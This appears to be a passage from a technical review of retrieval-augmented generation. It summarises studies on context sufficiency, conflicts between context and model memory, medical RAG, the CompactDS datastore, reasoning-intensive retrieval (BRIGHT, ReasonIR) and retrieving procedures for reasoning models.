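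Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. By this measure, 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions tested came with insufficient text, even though the benchmark itself supplies the passages.

When the retrieved text did not contain enough information to answer the question, models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Sometimes they had the answer in their weights, sometimes they could guess because the question was yes-or-no, and sometimes the text supplied part of the answer and the weights supplied the rest. When the text did contain enough information, models still made mistakes, and they gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

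Retrieval also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. The size of Gemini's drop may not mean much, because a model that declines every question has probably taken the prompt as an instruction to do so. GPT-4o also declined slightly less often with retrieval. When the retrieved text is insufficient, a model that declines less often will give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues reduced these errors by combining the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the models then answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%.

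### When the text and the weights disagree

Retrieved text sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training, and measurements of how often models follow the text vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these measurements. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when the text replaced it with a different name. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the text 96% of the time when the false passage was fluent and coherent. The proposed explanation is that the passages differed in quality, since a passage with one name swapped often reads oddly. That is plausible, but the two groups also tested models from different years.

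In the same comparison, plausible conflicting text lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for its own knowledge. One false statement accepted early in a chain of reasoning can spoil every later step.

Models may be most likely to resist retrieved text about facts that change, which is where retrieval should be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests in which the most consistent sign that a model would resist the supplied text was that the fact was changeable or disputed. This predicted resistance better than how well known the fact was, the signal Mallen and colleagues had used to decide when to search. The result also fits the earlier tests on football transfers.

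Research on attention heads, the small units that move information between words, suggests that it won't be simple to find the parts of a network that favor memory over retrieved text and turn them down. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that heads that favor the text can start to favor memory when the conflict between the two changes slightly, and vice versa.

Most of these tests ask for a single fact. *MemoReason* (2026) instead measures how memory interferes with reasoning over a document. It replaces familiar names, dates and numbers with invented ones but keeps the document's structure and the steps to the answer. If a model does worse on the altered version, its score on the original probably depended partly on memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) checks whether a model mentions the conflict in its answer or thinking trace, since a user who gets only one side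 can't tell there was a disagreement.

### How many steps can a document replace?

In *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?*, Liu, Lin and Liu (2024) tried to work out mathematically how much retrieved statements can help a model reason. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one below. A model that answers immediately can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other.

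Reasoning can be pictured as a tree, with the answer at the top and intermediate results in the layers below. If a document supplies one of these results, the model can skip any lower results needed only to produce it, so one document can save several steps. But the model has fewer layers to work through only if every result in a layer becomes unnecessary.

Let *p* be the probability that the documents supply a given result, *n* the number of results in the layer above, and *q* the probability that a given result is not used for a given one in that layer. If a share *t* of the results above are already unnecessary, the expected share in the current layer is

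$$f(t)=p+(1-p)\,q^{n}\left(q^{-nt}-1+t\right)$$

The first term covers the results that the documents supply, and the second covers any other results used only to derive results the model no longer needs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every layer has four results, that *q* is 0.5, and that the documents supply 40% of the results. Going down from layer to layer, the unnecessary share is 0.40, then 0.49, then 0.53, and it levels off at about 0.56. Treating the four results as independent, the chance that a whole layer disappears is 0.56⁴, or about 10%. If the documents supply 70% instead, the share keeps rising toward 1 and whole layers disappear. The tipping point is

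$$p=1-\frac{1}{q^{n}-n\ln q}$$

which is 0.65 in this example. Liu and colleagues put it at 0.7 or more for the trees that they consider realistic. Retrieved documents mostly explain basic concepts and seldom supply that many of the results close to the answer, so they conclude that retrieval usually saves only a few steps. The exception is a lucky search that returns something very close to the answer.

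Liu and colleagues' argument assumes, among other things, that extracting a result from a document takes fewer layers than working it out. They later call this assumption unrealistic, because the model must also determine which parts of the document are relevant. If someone asks how Bob feels and the text says that Alice is exhausted but Bob is excited, the model has to connect "exhausted" with Alice and identify that the question is about Bob. Attention compares words in pairs, and Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain size limits, a single layer cannot make such three-way judgments. Several layers may also fail, but this is only a conjecture.

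Suppose extracting a result from a document takes half as many layers as working it out, plus ten layers to judge whether the document is relevant. The document then saves time only if the result would otherwise take more than 20 layers. Documents usually supply results closer to the bottom of the tree, which take fewer layers, so they usually save no time.

A bigger problem for the theory is that the fixed number of layers limits only a model that has to answer at once. A model that writes out its steps runs all of its layers again for each new word and can build on what it has written, so the number of dependent steps has no fixed limit, as Liu and colleagues also say. For today's reasoning models, their argument therefore shows at most that a document may save some of the writing, not that documents can't help these models solve harder problems. The argument also covers only documents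 that supply intermediate results, and a passage that explains a method may help without supplying any.

The experiments use fact questions from Natural Questions to measure how well models ignore distractors, and they don't test the tree. Putting the question both before and after the documents raised Llama 3's score from 62% to 67% with a useful document, and from 41% to 53% when a distractor was added. With the distractor, the same change lowered Vicuna's score from 52% to 44%. These results support the claim that filtering text is difficult, but they provide no evidence about how many steps a document can replace.

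### Ten sets of medical questions

Medicine seems well suited to retrieval because it has a large, reliable literature and its questions often require both facts and judgment. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They compared four search methods and four datastores, whose contents included 16.2 million abstracts from the medical research database PubMed and posts from Yahoo Answers. Each model received the top five documents.

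They conclude that retrieval gives small and inconsistent gains, usually within 1–2 points. That fits the open-ended questions, where the largest average gain was 1.18 points on a score that measures overlap with the reference answer. On the multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered the score, sometimes by much more than 2 points. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of exam questions, with the lowest and highest results across the four datastores.

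| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.3 | 79.7–81.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 85.6 | 84.0–84.9 |

PubMed abstracts and Yahoo posts gave similar results, which is odd if the models were learning medicine from the documents. The scores without retrieval are also surprisingly high. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8% on MedQA, while Shao and colleagues measured 36.6% for a slightly smaller Llama 2. Newer training probably explains part of the gap, but the scoring may differ too. Retrieval can add little when a model already answers more than four out of five questions correctly.

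Nourbakhsh and colleagues then picked 100 yes, no or maybe questions about medical research for which a language model judged that all four search methods had found enough information. Documents from BM25 raised the larger Llama's accuracy from 41% to 66%, while the larger Qwen's went from 38% to 35%. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but Llama's gain is too large for that. Qwen models of both sizes gained nothing, so how well a model uses evidence seems to depend on its training as well as its size. Adding 20 unrelated documents reduced the larger Llama's accuracy to 26%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

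They interpret all this as evidence that models use retrieved text poorly, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. They also did not test rerankers, repeated searches or the strongest commercial models.

An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues (2024) found much larger gains. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, it tested 41 combinations of datastore, search method and model on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18%. Most of the models were large, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The 18% is the best of many combinations, so it doesn't contradict a small average gain. The models also differ in age, and the older ones probably lacked more of the knowledge that the documents supplied.

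## Does one-shot retrieval help on reasoning problems if the documents are better?

Several of the disappointing results come from systems that searched Wikipedia, research abstracts or general web text. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the documents were part of the problem. A question about quantum mechanics or property law may need a textbook or a solved problem, and Wikipedia has few of either. They built CompactDS, a broader and cleaner datastore than earlier ones, and gave models the best three or ten passages from a single search. Scores rose on five benchmarks, most of which had seemed poorly suited to retrieval. This is the best evidence that one-shot retrieval can help with such problems, but the gains are smaller for stronger models, and much of the help seems to come from supplying knowledge the model lacks.

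### Filtering the web

CompactDS holds 380 billion words from twelve sources. The largest is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Lyu and colleagues expected most of it to be useless for retrieval. They started from two cleaned versions, C4 and DCLM-Baseline, which other groups had made for training language models. They ran DCLM-Baseline through a classifier that rates how educational a page is and kept only the highly rated pages. These steps cut the crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion.

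The other 209 billion words come from Wikipedia, books, mathematical web pages and proofs, academic papers, computer code, the forums Stack Exchange and Reddit, and educational text taken from PDFs, which web crawls often lack. Lyu and colleagues split everything into about 1.9 billion passages of 256 words.

### Searching 1.9 billion passages

Keeping a full vector for every passage in memory would take more than 5 terabytes, so CompactDS searches in two stages. For the first, the dense retriever Contriever turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. CompactDS groups these vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question. It also splits each vector into 256 pieces of three numbers and replaces each piece with the closest entry from a list of typical pieces. This shrinks each vector from 3,072 bytes to about 250, and the index fits into 456 gigabytes of memory.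 The compression loses some accuracy, and in a test on two of the sources, this rough search found about 80% of the top ten passages that an exact search found.

The second pass rescores the 1,000 best candidates with GRIT, a stronger encoder with 7 billion weights. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers each and stay on disk, which is much cheaper than memory. The system reads only the candidates' vectors, calculates their exact inner products with the question's vector, and returns the best few. The whole search takes less than a second.

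The benefit of the second pass comes from the stronger encoder. With ten passages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.8% over the five benchmarks after the first pass alone, 53.6% when Contriever also did the exact scoring in the second pass, and 55.1% when GRIT did it.

### What a small model gained

These results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and ten passages per question. AGI Eval consists of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for universities and law schools.

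| Benchmark | Questions | Does the model write out its steps? | Closed-book | With CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | No | 68.9 | 75.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,400 | No | 39.8 | 53.1 |
| AGI Eval | 800 | No | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 700 | Yes | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| GPQA | 448 | Yes | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| Average | | | 48.3 | 55.1 |

Lyu and colleagues mostly report relative gains, so they give the 13.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro as 33%. The figures for single benchmarks are not very stable. The reported gain on GPQA rose from 14% in the first version of the study to 26% in the conference version, while the gain on MATH fell from 19% to 14%.

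The gain on MMLU-Pro is the largest, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning because many mistakes on that benchmark come from missing knowledge. Llama also had to answer immediately, and writing out its steps might have brought part of the gain without retrieval. MATH is a better test because Llama wrote out its steps and still solved about 63 more of the 700 problems with retrieval. On GPQA it got 11 more questions right, and its closed-book score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

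The passages that Lyu and colleagues reproduce help in several ways. One MMLU-Pro question asks which application does not suit a hash table, a way of storing data for fast lookup. A version of the system with a reranker found a passage stating that hash tables are a poor choice for searching over a range of values, which nearly answers the question. A MATH problem asks for the volume of a sphere, given the volume of the cylinder that encloses it, and the system found a forum post that derives the relationship between the two volumes. A GPQA question asks about excited hydrogen atoms in the atmosphere of the star Sirius. Contriever alone returned a passage that mentioned Sirius and its temperature but not hydrogen, while GRIT found a similar problem and its solution. The benchmark scores don't show how much of the gain comes from facts and how much from methods.

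Giving Llama more than ten passages did not help. On MATH and GPQA its scores fell sharply, because it began to return blank answers.

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised the same model's MMLU score by 10 points, an even larger gain. They retrieved from text of the kind used in pre-training and spent extra computation working through the results. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that models benefit from searching text they have already trained on.

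### Which documents helped

Lyu and colleagues searched each source separately to see which ones mattered. This table gives some of the results, with three passages per question and only the first pass of the search.

| Datastore | MMLU-Pro | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 41.9 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
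| Educational text | 47.4 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Mathematical text | 44.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| All twelve sources | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Retrieving from the 2018 Wikipedia, the only datastore in many retrieval studies, raised scores by 0.7 points on average but slightly lowered the MATH score. Many earlier experiments therefore probably underestimated how much retrieval can help on reasoning benchmarks.

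These numbers support a weaker claim than Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that a diverse datastore is critical. The mathematical text makes up only 2% of the words in CompactDS, yet on its own it came within 0.6 points of the whole collection on average and beat it on MATH. The main benefit of combining sources seems to be that nobody has to know in advance which one suits a question. When Lyu and colleagues left out one source at a time, removing the mathematical text lowered the average most, by 1.2 points, while removing one collection of academic papers raised it by 0.8 points. Passages from that collection had apparently been displacing more useful ones.

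### Google instead of the datastore

Lyu and colleagues also sent the questions to Google. They extracted the text from the ten results, cut it into chunks of up to 512 words, and gave Llama the three chunks that Contriever ranked highest. Llama's average score rose from 48.3% to 51.3%, less than half the gain from CompactDS. On MMLU-Pro, the score was 42.8% with Google and 53.1% with CompactDS.

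The comparison was somewhat unfair to Google. Some exam questions were too long or complex to work as searches, and many websites blocked the program that downloaded the pages. Lyu and colleagues also filtered Google's results more strictly for leaked test questions than they filtered their own datastore. But even without that filter, Google reached only 46.4% on MMLU-Pro, so the filter explains at most part of the gap.

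Google found some useful documents that CompactDS lacks, such as lecture notes and problem sets in PDF form. Using only the PDFs from Google's results gave 34.6% on GPQA, compared with 32.4% for CompactDS. Merging Google's results with those from CompactDS added only about half a point on each of the three benchmarks where Lyu and colleagues tried it.

### Stronger models gain less

Lyu and colleagues gave the same datastore and ten passages to Llama 3.3 70B, one of the strongest open models at the time.

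| Benchmark | 8B, closed-book | 8B, with CompactDS | 70B, closed-book | 70B, with CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

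The average gain shrank from 6.8 points with the smaller model to 2.4 with the larger one, partly because the larger model makes fewer mistakes that retrieval could fix. Retrieval removed a similar share of each model's errors on two benchmarks. On MATH it removed about 17% for both models, and on MMLU-Pro it removed 22% for the smaller model and 18% for the larger one.

On GPQA, however, the larger model got worse in all three subjects, answering about 18 fewer of the 448 questions correctly. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model's closed-book score was already much higher because it is better at reasoning step by step. That would explain a small gain but not a loss. Distractors are a more likely cause, because this model could often solve the problems alone.

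Retrieval also helped two other small models, raising Mistral 7B's average score from 37.1% to 42.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 57.0% to 61.6%. Lyu and colleagues then tried QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Retrieval from CompactDS raised its score from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond and from 91.0% to 93.2% on MATH-500. Google did as well on GPQA-Diamond and slightly better on MATH-500, at 94.0%, so CompactDS no longer had an advantage over Google with this model.

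These gains amount to 10 questions out of 198 and 11 out of 500, so chance could explain much of them. Wu and colleagues later used the same datastore with several reasoning models and often found little gain or a loss.

### Passages chosen with the answer in hand

To estimate how much better search could help, Lyu and colleagues ran a test with oracle passages, which they chose using the right answer. For each question *q* with right answer *a*, they took 100 passages from the first pass of the search and gave each passage *p* the score

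$$s(p)=P(a\mid p,q)-P(a\mid q)$$

A passage's score is how much it raises the probability that the 8-billion-parameter Llama assigns to the right answer. The three highest-scoring passages then went into the prompt. The test covered only MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval.

| Model | Passages | MMLU-Pro | AGI Eval | Average, including MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | None | 39.8 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
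| Llama, 8B | Best result with ordinary retrieval | 53.1 | 60.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama, 8B | Oracle | 63.1 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama, 70B | None | 57.8 | 71.1 | 70.1 |

With the oracle passages, the small model slightly beat a closed-book model almost nine times its size. The useful passages were therefore often among the 100 candidates, but ordinary search ranked them too low. The small model was well behind on AGI Eval, where retrieval had also helped little in the earlier tests. The larger model also improved with ordinary retrieval, to about 74% on the same average, so ideal passages did not fully make up for the difference in size.

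The oracle result also overstates what a better retriever could achieve, because some passages raise the probability of the right answer by accident. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 2% chance of leading the model to choose the right option. Among 100 such passages, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and this method would find it. A real retriever doesn't have access to the answer, so it can't pick out these lucky passages.

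Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though. Lyu and colleagues applied the same selection to chunks from Google's results, and the MMLU-Pro score reached only 48.2%, compared with 63.1% for CompactDS. If any 100 passages were likely to include some that helped by chance, the two scores should be closer. But Google's chunks came from at most ten documents per question, so they varied less and were less likely to include such passages.

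Even a perfect version of this test would measure any kind of help, not just help with reasoning. For the hash table question, the oracle also favored a passage that gave the answer directly. The test therefore shows that CompactDS contains a lot of text that could help a small model pick the right option, but not that the text would improve the model's reasoning.

### When the right passage looks nothing like the question

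If useful passages are often in the datastore but rank too low, the retriever needs to improve. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether boiled seawater is safe to drink. The document that answers the question describes what happens to dissolved salt when water boils. To connect the two, a retriever has to infer that the salt stays behind, which it can't do by matching words or topics alone.

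*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, is the standard benchmark for this kind of search. It has 1,384 real questions in twelve sets. Seven sets come from Stack Exchange and cover subjects from biology to robotics. Their relevant documents are web pages that good answers link to. In the other five, the task is to find programming documentation, solved problems that use the same method or theorem as the question, or the theorem itself. The questions average 194 tokens, compared with 20 in Natural Questions.

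The usual score is nDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for putting relevant passages near the top of its first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the sum for a perfect ranking. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If a question has one relevant passage, a retriever scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for ranking it third, 29 for ranking it tenth, and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten.

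Ordinary retrievers did badly. An embedding model that led a general leaderboard for text search with 59.0 scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT, and BM25 scored 14.5. Searching with a language model's reasoning about the question helped a great deal. With GPT-4's reasoning, BM25 scored 27.0, higher than any of the original dense retrievers scored with the plain question. The reasoning probably includes terms missing from the question, such as "dissolved salt", that BM25 can match.

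Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, had experts check the passages labeled relevant to BRIGHT's Stack Exchange questions, and a notable share were only weakly related to the question. Their revised version, BRIGHT-Pro, splits 739 questions into an average of 3.7 parts each, such as separate premises of the answer, and gives a retriever more credit for covering several parts than for finding the same evidence repeatedly.

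### Training a retriever on hard questions

Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, trained a retriever specifically for reasoning problems. They argue that earlier retrievers struggled because they were trained on short factual questions whose answers a document states directly. No large collection of hard questions paired with useful documents existed, so the team had a language model write one.

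Shao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a document with educational content and asked it to think about the background knowledge and typical problem-solving patterns involved. The model then had to write a difficult question that the document would help with, but that a reader could understand without it. In a separate step, the model wrote a distractor for the question. Karpukhin and colleagues had taken DPR's distractors from BM25's top results, but Shao and colleagues avoided this because existing search was too weak on hard questions to find good distractors, and might have returned useful documents that training would then treat as wrong.

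Shao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a dense retriever on about 100,000 of these hard examples, 245,000 examples with questions of widely varying length, and 1.4 million examples from public datasets, using a training formula much like DPR's. It scored 19.6 on BRIGHT with public data alone, 23.2 with the varied-length examples added, and 24.4 with the hard examples as well. When they replaced the hard questions with easy ones about similar documents, the score fell to 22.3, so the difficulty of the questions mattered.

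This retriever, ReasonIR-8B, beat the earlier ones on BRIGHT, including the two encoders in CompactDS, Contriever (11.1) and GRIT (20.9). But Shao and colleagues took the documents for their hard questions from BRIGHT's own collection, so ReasonIR-8B had trained on some of the documents it later had to find. This may have raised its score, although it had not trained on the test questions.

Scores have risen quickly since. The table puts ReasonIR-8B beside later results, which come from different groups and test setups.

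| System | Search | nDCG@10 on BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original question | 14.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Original question | 24.4 |
| Best single retriever in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* | Original question | 28.9 |
| ReasonIR-8B | Question rewritten by GPT-4 | 29.9 |
| AURA | Retriever writes its own reasoning first | 34.7 |
| ReasonIR-8B with a reranker | Question rewritten by GPT-4 | 36.9 |
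| Best agent in *A New Role for Relevance* | Many searches | 53.4 |

*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) collects published scores for retrievers that search with the original question. AURA, from *Learning When to Think* (2026), does its own reasoning about the question before searching, so it doesn't need a separate model such as GPT-4. The highest score, from *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), does not measure one-shot retrieval, because GPT-5.4-mini searches repeatedly and ranks what it finds. Rerankers also help. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), the best commercial rerankers raised the score of a weak first search from 13.7 to 23.5, and the best general-purpose model used as a reranker reached 26.3.

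Shao and colleagues also tested whether better search led to better answers, using a filtered version of MassiveDS as the datastore. Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU questions, and Qwen2.5 7B answered the GPQA questions.

| Retriever | BRIGHT | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | | 71.1 | 31.3 |
| Contriever | 11.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| GRIT | 20.9 | 74.1 | 32.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 75.0 | 38.4 |

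ReasonIR-8B added 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 on GPQA. The GPQA scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, so the gain would be 14 questions. The retrievers rank in the same order on MMLU as on BRIGHT, but on GPQA Contriever beat GRIT with only about half its BRIGHT score, so a better BRIGHT score doesn't guarantee better answers.

When the answering model rewrote the questions before the search, ReasonIR-8B's MMLU score rose slightly, to 75.6%, but its GPQA score fell from 38.4% to 35.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model with 7 billion weights can't write good searches for graduate-level science. On BRIGHT, GPT-4 had rewritten the questions instead.

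## Does it help more to retrieve worked solutions than documents?

Documents from CompactDS, Lyu et al.'s broad datastore, helped ordinary models with hard problems. Reasoning models, which write a long thinking trace before answering, often gain little from the same documents or do worse. Wu et al. and Arabzadeh et al. suspected that these models lack a method more often than a fact, so they gave them material from earlier solutions instead. This raised scores more reliably than documents did, especially for weaker models. But some of the gain comes from other features of the experiments, and the advantage over ordinary web pages is small for the strongest models.

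### Documents and reasoning models

Wu and colleagues first compared three ordinary models with reasoning models from the same families. One pair was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a version of it trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. Each model received three passages from CompactDS with every question from AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The ordinary models improved modestly. The reasoning models scored much higher without the passages, which helped them little and sometimes lowered their scores.

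The losses were large for Qwen3-32B, the strongest model in the main experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. Google supplied ten results per question.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | CompactDS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 79.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.6 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.9 | 60.2 | 67.8 |
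| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 38.7 | 26.7 | 38.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 46.5 | 28.4 | 42.6 |

CompactDS lowered the score on all six tests. Google search raised it by 18 points on AIME 2025 but by less than one point on AIME 2024, an odd difference that amounts to only five or six problems. Documents can therefore help a reasoning model, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the losses. Lyu and colleagues had also measured a five-point gain from CompactDS on GPQA-Diamond with the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

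Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The models were not trained to use retrieved passages to guide their reasoning. Also, searching with the whole question finds text on its general topic, which may have little to do with the step where the model is stuck.

To test the second explanation, they removed the search and had GPT-5.2 write a paragraph of 100 to 200 tokens to help with each test problem. One version contained facts, and the other described a procedure for that type of problem. GPT-5.2 was told not to include any steps toward a solution in the facts, or calculations and concrete numbers in the procedures. The table shows how many points each kind of paragraph added, averaged over the three benchmarks.

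| Model family | Ordinary model, facts | Ordinary model, procedure | Reasoning model, facts | Reasoning model, procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.7 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.2 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.1 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Procedures helped more than facts in all six averages, and in 14 of the 18 results behind them. The margin was never more than 3.3 points, though, so most of the gain came from having a relevant paragraph of either kind. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model in the last row, hardly gained, and on AIME both kinds of paragraph lowered its score slightly. GPT-5.2 could probably solve many of these problems itself, so its advice may have pointed toward the right approach in a way that no stored text would.

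### A datastore of procedures

Wu and colleagues built a datastore of procedures, which they call Reasoning Memory. They started from Nemotron, a public Nvidia collection of problems paired with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept one solution for each of about 3 million science problems, 170,000 mathematics problems and 34,000 programming problems. They then used QwQ-32B to split each solution into about ten general subquestions and write a procedure of about 200 words for each, which produced 32 million pairs of subquestion and procedure.

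One stored problem is about a museum that prints ticket codes in an unknown number base. One of its subquestions is how to convert a number from any base to base 10, and the matching procedure explains that each digit is multiplied by a power of the base, with no mention of the museum in either.

When the system receives a new problem, it starts the model's thinking trace with an unfinished sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model's continuation of that sentence becomes the search query. ReasonIR-8B, the retriever that Shao and colleagues trained on hard questions, finds the stored subquestions closest to this query. The system then pastes one of the matching procedures into the trace, and the model continues from there.

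A problem from AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The DeepSeek version of Llama searched for the decimal value of 17 in base *b*, and the search returned the conversion procedure. The model then wrote 17 as *b* + 7. The other number, 97, is 9*b* + 7, which equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, so *b* + 7 has to divide 56. Since *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56, which gives *b* = 21 or *b* = 49 and a sum of 70. The retrieved procedure covers the routine conversion but not the step that solves the problem, which is rewriting one number as a multiple of the other plus a remainder.

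Another of their successful examples is harder to credit to retrieval. In the problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. The search returned a procedure for dividing 3.6 by 1.6. The model ignored the decimals, multiplied 834 by 3/2 and got 1,251.

### Many attempts, and the shortest ones kept

Reasoning Memory also makes several attempts at each problem. In the smaller setup it has a budget of eight attempts, which it divides among three procedures, and it keeps four. In the larger one it divides 30 attempts among ten procedures and keeps eight. It chooses by length, on the theory that a model that is unsure of itself keeps branching and backtracking. Each attempt gets the score

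$$\tilde r=\frac{\text{longest}-\text{length}}{\text{longest}-\text{shortest}}$$

where the longest and shortest are among all attempts at that problem. The shortest attempt scores 1 and the longest 0. The system averages the scores for each procedure, drops any procedure with an average of 0.1 or less, and keeps the shortest attempts among the rest. With invented lengths and two attempts per procedure, this works as follows.

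| Procedure | Lengths in tokens | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 and 6,000 | 1.00 and 0.88 | 0.94 |
| B | 8,000 and 12,000 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C | 19,000 and 20,000 | 0.06 and 0.00 | 0.03 |

The system drops C and keeps the four attempts under A and B. If three of those four are right, the problem counts as 75% solved.

Selection by length needs no retrieval, so Wu and colleagues also tested it alone with the same budget. The next table separates the effects of retrieval and selection for a budget of eight attempts.

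| Model | Benchmark | Neither | Selection only | Selection and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 51.1 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench, newer | 21.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 72.5 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 43.8 | 48.4 | 52.2 |
| | LiveCodeBench, newer | 26.6 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
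| | GPQA-Diamond | 66.9 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench, newer | 46.5 | 44.4 | 50.3 |

On AIME 2024, OpenThinker3-7B gained 25.5 points, 14.2 from selection and 11.3 from the procedures. Selection may help because it discards the longest attempts first, and these include any that reached the 32,768-token limit without an answer.

Retrieved procedures beat selection alone in 34 of 36 comparisons across models, benchmarks and budgets, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain. Both exceptions came from Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where procedures lowered the score from 69.9% to 67.4% with eight attempts and made no difference with thirty. Perhaps the model could already find suitable approaches to these questions without retrieval.

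Wu and colleagues tested whether pausing to write a query could explain the gain. With 30 attempts, OpenThinker3-7B scored 64.7% on AIME 2024 with selection alone, 54.7% when it wrote a query but received nothing back, and 75.8% when it received procedures. The gain therefore came from the retrieved text.

It is less clear that the text had to be a procedure. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B scored 76.7% both with Reasoning Memory and with plain Google results used without selection. When Wu and colleagues added selection to the Google version, the two systems were within about a point of each other on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, and Reasoning Memory was 2.6 points ahead on the older programming problems. But OpenThinker3-7B scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 with Google and selection, 25 points lower than with procedures. Smaller models seem to need the method stated explicitly, or at least to have more trouble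 with long web pages.

Retrieving full solutions from the same collection lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 78.9% to 68.3% when the prompt contained the openings of three solutions, and to 62.9% when it contained a summary of one. Storing a whole solution under its original question, rather than in pieces, lowered the average over three benchmarks from 44.9% to 43.1% with DeepSeek's version of Llama and 30 attempts. Procedures taken only from programming solutions worked better than those taken only from mathematics, even on AIME. Wu and colleagues suggest that habits such as listing cases and checking constraints may carry over between subjects. If so, a close match between procedure and problem can't be essential.

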